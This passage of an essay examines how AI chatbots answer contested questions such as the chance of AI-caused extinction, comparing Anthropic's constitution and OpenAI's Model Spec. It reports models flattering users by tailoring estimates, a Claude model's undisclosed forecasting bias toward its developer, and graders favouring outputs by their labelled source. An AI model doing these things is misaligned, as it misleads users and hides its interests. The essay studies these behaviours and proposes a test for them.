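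> Nobody knows, and informed people disagree widely. When a 2023 survey asked 1,321 AI researchers, the median answer was 5%, but about one in twenty said 70% or more. Superforecasters tend to give much lower figures than specialists. People with low estimates argue that many separate things would have to go wrong, and that we would have time to respond. People with high estimates argue that we don't know how to control systems more capable than we are, and that competition discourages caution. I'd say about 10%, but that probably echoes surveys like this one, and the company that built me sells AI.

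That is a little over 100 words, less than the 150 that Kauk allowed for explanations. The model's own estimate comes last because, in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, reading background information first weakened the effect of an anchor. A chatbot could also randomize whether the low or the high case comes first, so that users who stop reading early don't all stop after the same argument.

### Asking first, and the risk of flattery

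Asking for the user's own estimate first gives them something to compare the model's answer with. This only partly protects against anchoring, since people in the advice experiments gave their own answers first and still changed them a lot. Asking questions may help people reason better. In the car-parts experiment by Maier and colleagues, a model that asked questions improved people's ideas without making those ideas more alike.

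However, someone with a meeting in ten minutes may not want to be questioned. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A user who has never thought about the subject might also make up a number and then feel obliged to defend it.

The bigger risk comes in the model's next reply. Once users have given their own estimates, such as 2% or 40%, the model can tailor its answer to please them. If its estimate moves in step with each user's view, the spread of views across the group doesn't shrink. Flattery would then look like a complete success if judged only by that spread, even though nobody has learned anything and everyone may have become more confident.

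If a model instead gives the person at 2% the best case for worrying and the person at 40% the best case for staying calm, their views will probably move closer together. Honestly challenging people can therefore narrow the range of views more than flattering them does, so developers shouldn't try to maximize that range. The disagreements worth protecting are those that remain after each side has heard the other's best arguments.

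This suggests that a model's estimate shouldn't depend on who is asking, though its choice of arguments can. It could give both people an estimate of 10%, then raise the arguments each had left out.

In Sorensen and colleagues' second kind of pluralism, *steerable pluralism*, a model can faithfully answer from a perspective that someone specifies. The student could ask how a person who thinks the danger is exaggerated would answer, and then how an alarmed researcher would. Both answers would be honest because the student knows whose view each one represents. They would become misleading flattery if the model guessed which perspective the student would like and presented it as its own assessment.

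OpenAI makes much the same distinction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Spec lets users and developers explicitly ask for a particular perspective. Otherwise, the model should approach questions objectively and not infer a preferred perspective from what it thinks people want to hear.

### Drawing a position at random

If giving everyone the same answer narrows a group's views, a company could give different people different answers. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's views beforehand and τ the standard deviation of the answers they receive. As before, each person's new view is (1 − w)x + wa. The draw takes no account of the person's old view *x*, so *x* and the answer *a* are independent and the variances of the two terms simply add:

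variance of new views = (1 − w)²σ² + w²τ²

The table applies this to the researchers' estimates, with σ = 23 and w = 0.5.

| Answers that people receive | τ | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer for everyone | 0 | 11.5 |
| Answers that vary as much as today's models | 6 | 11.9 |
| Answers that vary as much as the researchers' | 23 | 16.3 |
| 100% for about one person in six, 0% for the rest | 36.8 | 21.7 |

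To keep the standard deviation at 23 points, τ would have to be √3 × 23, or about 40, which is impossible if the average answer stays at the researchers' mean of 16.2%. Answers with that mean vary most when the chatbot tells 16.2% of people that extinction is certain and everyone else that it is impossible (the bottom row), and even then the range of views would narrow slightly.

The third row is an example of Sorensen and colleagues' remaining kind, *distributional pluralism*, in which a model's answers over many draws match those of a chosen population. Even a model that reproduced the researchers' answers perfectly would cut the standard deviation of their views by 29%, because each person would average their own view with a random colleague's. The developer would also have to choose the population, and superforecasters would give a very different distribution from AI researchers. Distributional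 pluralism is useful for predicting survey results but is a strange way to advise one person.

Differences of opinion that come from randomly drawn answers also lack most of what makes disagreement valuable. In the third row, the draw accounts for half of the remaining variance. The correlation between people's old and new views falls to 0.71, whereas a single shared answer would pull everyone's views closer together without changing their order. If the aide now says 30% and a colleague says 8%, each would normally suspect that the other knows something they don't. But they may differ only because they drew different answers, in which case neither can learn anything from the difference.

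Picking a view at random without telling the user is also dishonest. The model would present the view as a conclusion it had drawn from the evidence, and someone who happened to get the answer "60%" might change careers because of it. The model could avoid this by saying that it had picked one of several serious positions at random, but then it might as well describe the others.

Random variation in a model's answers is more useful when people are deciding what to try than when they are deciding what to believe. If six laboratories ask a model for a neglected approach to AI safety and get six different suggestions, everyone can learn something from their experiments, even though the projects were assigned at random.

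### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Refusing to answer does not directly narrow the range of views, because it gives people no number to move towards. But they can ask another chatbot, which may give a figure such as 10%. A refusal is also dishonest if the model claims to have no view but gives much the same figure whenever someone insists.

Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to openly decline to answer but discourages vagueness, asking it to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage people to think independently. One reason is that a model that talks to so many people can influence society in ways an individual can't. On contested political topics, Claude should generally keep its opinions to itself, as many professionals do with the public.

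OpenAI arrives at similar advice through different reasoning. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values behind the October Spec as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants undermines that person's agency. The model can point out overlooked consequences and help someone reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would conclude as a decision they have already made. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also says that the company doesn't want to adjudicate morality broadly.

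Both companies want their models to be balanced by default and honest about uncertainty, and they want users to reach their own conclusions. They differ more in method. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. 日本時事新聞 explains that the Spec gives each rule one of five levels of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override the top level, but users can switch off many of the defaults below it. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided case about extinction.

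The extinction question is both a forecast and a political controversy, because the estimate affects arguments about regulation. Honesty is a reason for the model to give its best estimate, but the concern about steering millions of people is a reason to keep quiet.

A reasonable compromise is for the model to give its own figure when someone asks for it, disclosing its sources and the company's interest, and to describe other people's views when someone asks what experts think. It needn't volunteer an opinion on whether governments should slow AI development. Giving the figure still influences the people who ask for it, but withholding it to keep the population's views varied would put the group's interest ahead of theirs without their consent.

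The October Spec may not help a model much with contested questions about AI. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when a choice is difficult. In one example that 日本時事新聞 describes, a user who once asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception. That seems sensible, but the example gives little guidance on how to share an uncertain estimate with millions of people.

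### Whether models follow these rules

In February 2025, OpenAI published preliminary results showing that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024, but still had "significant room for growth". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) later presented a set of tests for measuring compliance. When OpenAI released the October 2026 Spec, it said that its models still didn't fully reflect the document.

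The experiments by Pradhan and colleagues are a more specific check, though they weren't designed to test either document. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to side with the user, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's rule against telling people what they want to hear, although the model came out before the October Spec. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to avoid reaching a verdict, which fits Anthropic's preference for restraint. But the Claude models' forecasts had an undisclosed bias towards Anthropic, which doesn't fit the company's standard of honesty.

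Instructions to be fair don't always work. In another test by Betley and colleagues, coding agents graded pieces of text and gave higher marks to those labelled as coming from more capable models. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers point out that such biases may be hard to remove through training, because they don't show up in any single answer.

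To see how well a model handles the extinction question, a tester could ask it many times, sometimes as a user who says the risk is 1%, sometimes as one who says 50%, and sometimes without stating a view. The average estimate should be about the same in all three cases, and any difference would measure flattery. The tester could then check how often the replies mention published surveys and the developer's interest, and ask people who hold each position whether the model described it fairly. Running the test on several companies' models would show whether they all leave out the same positions.
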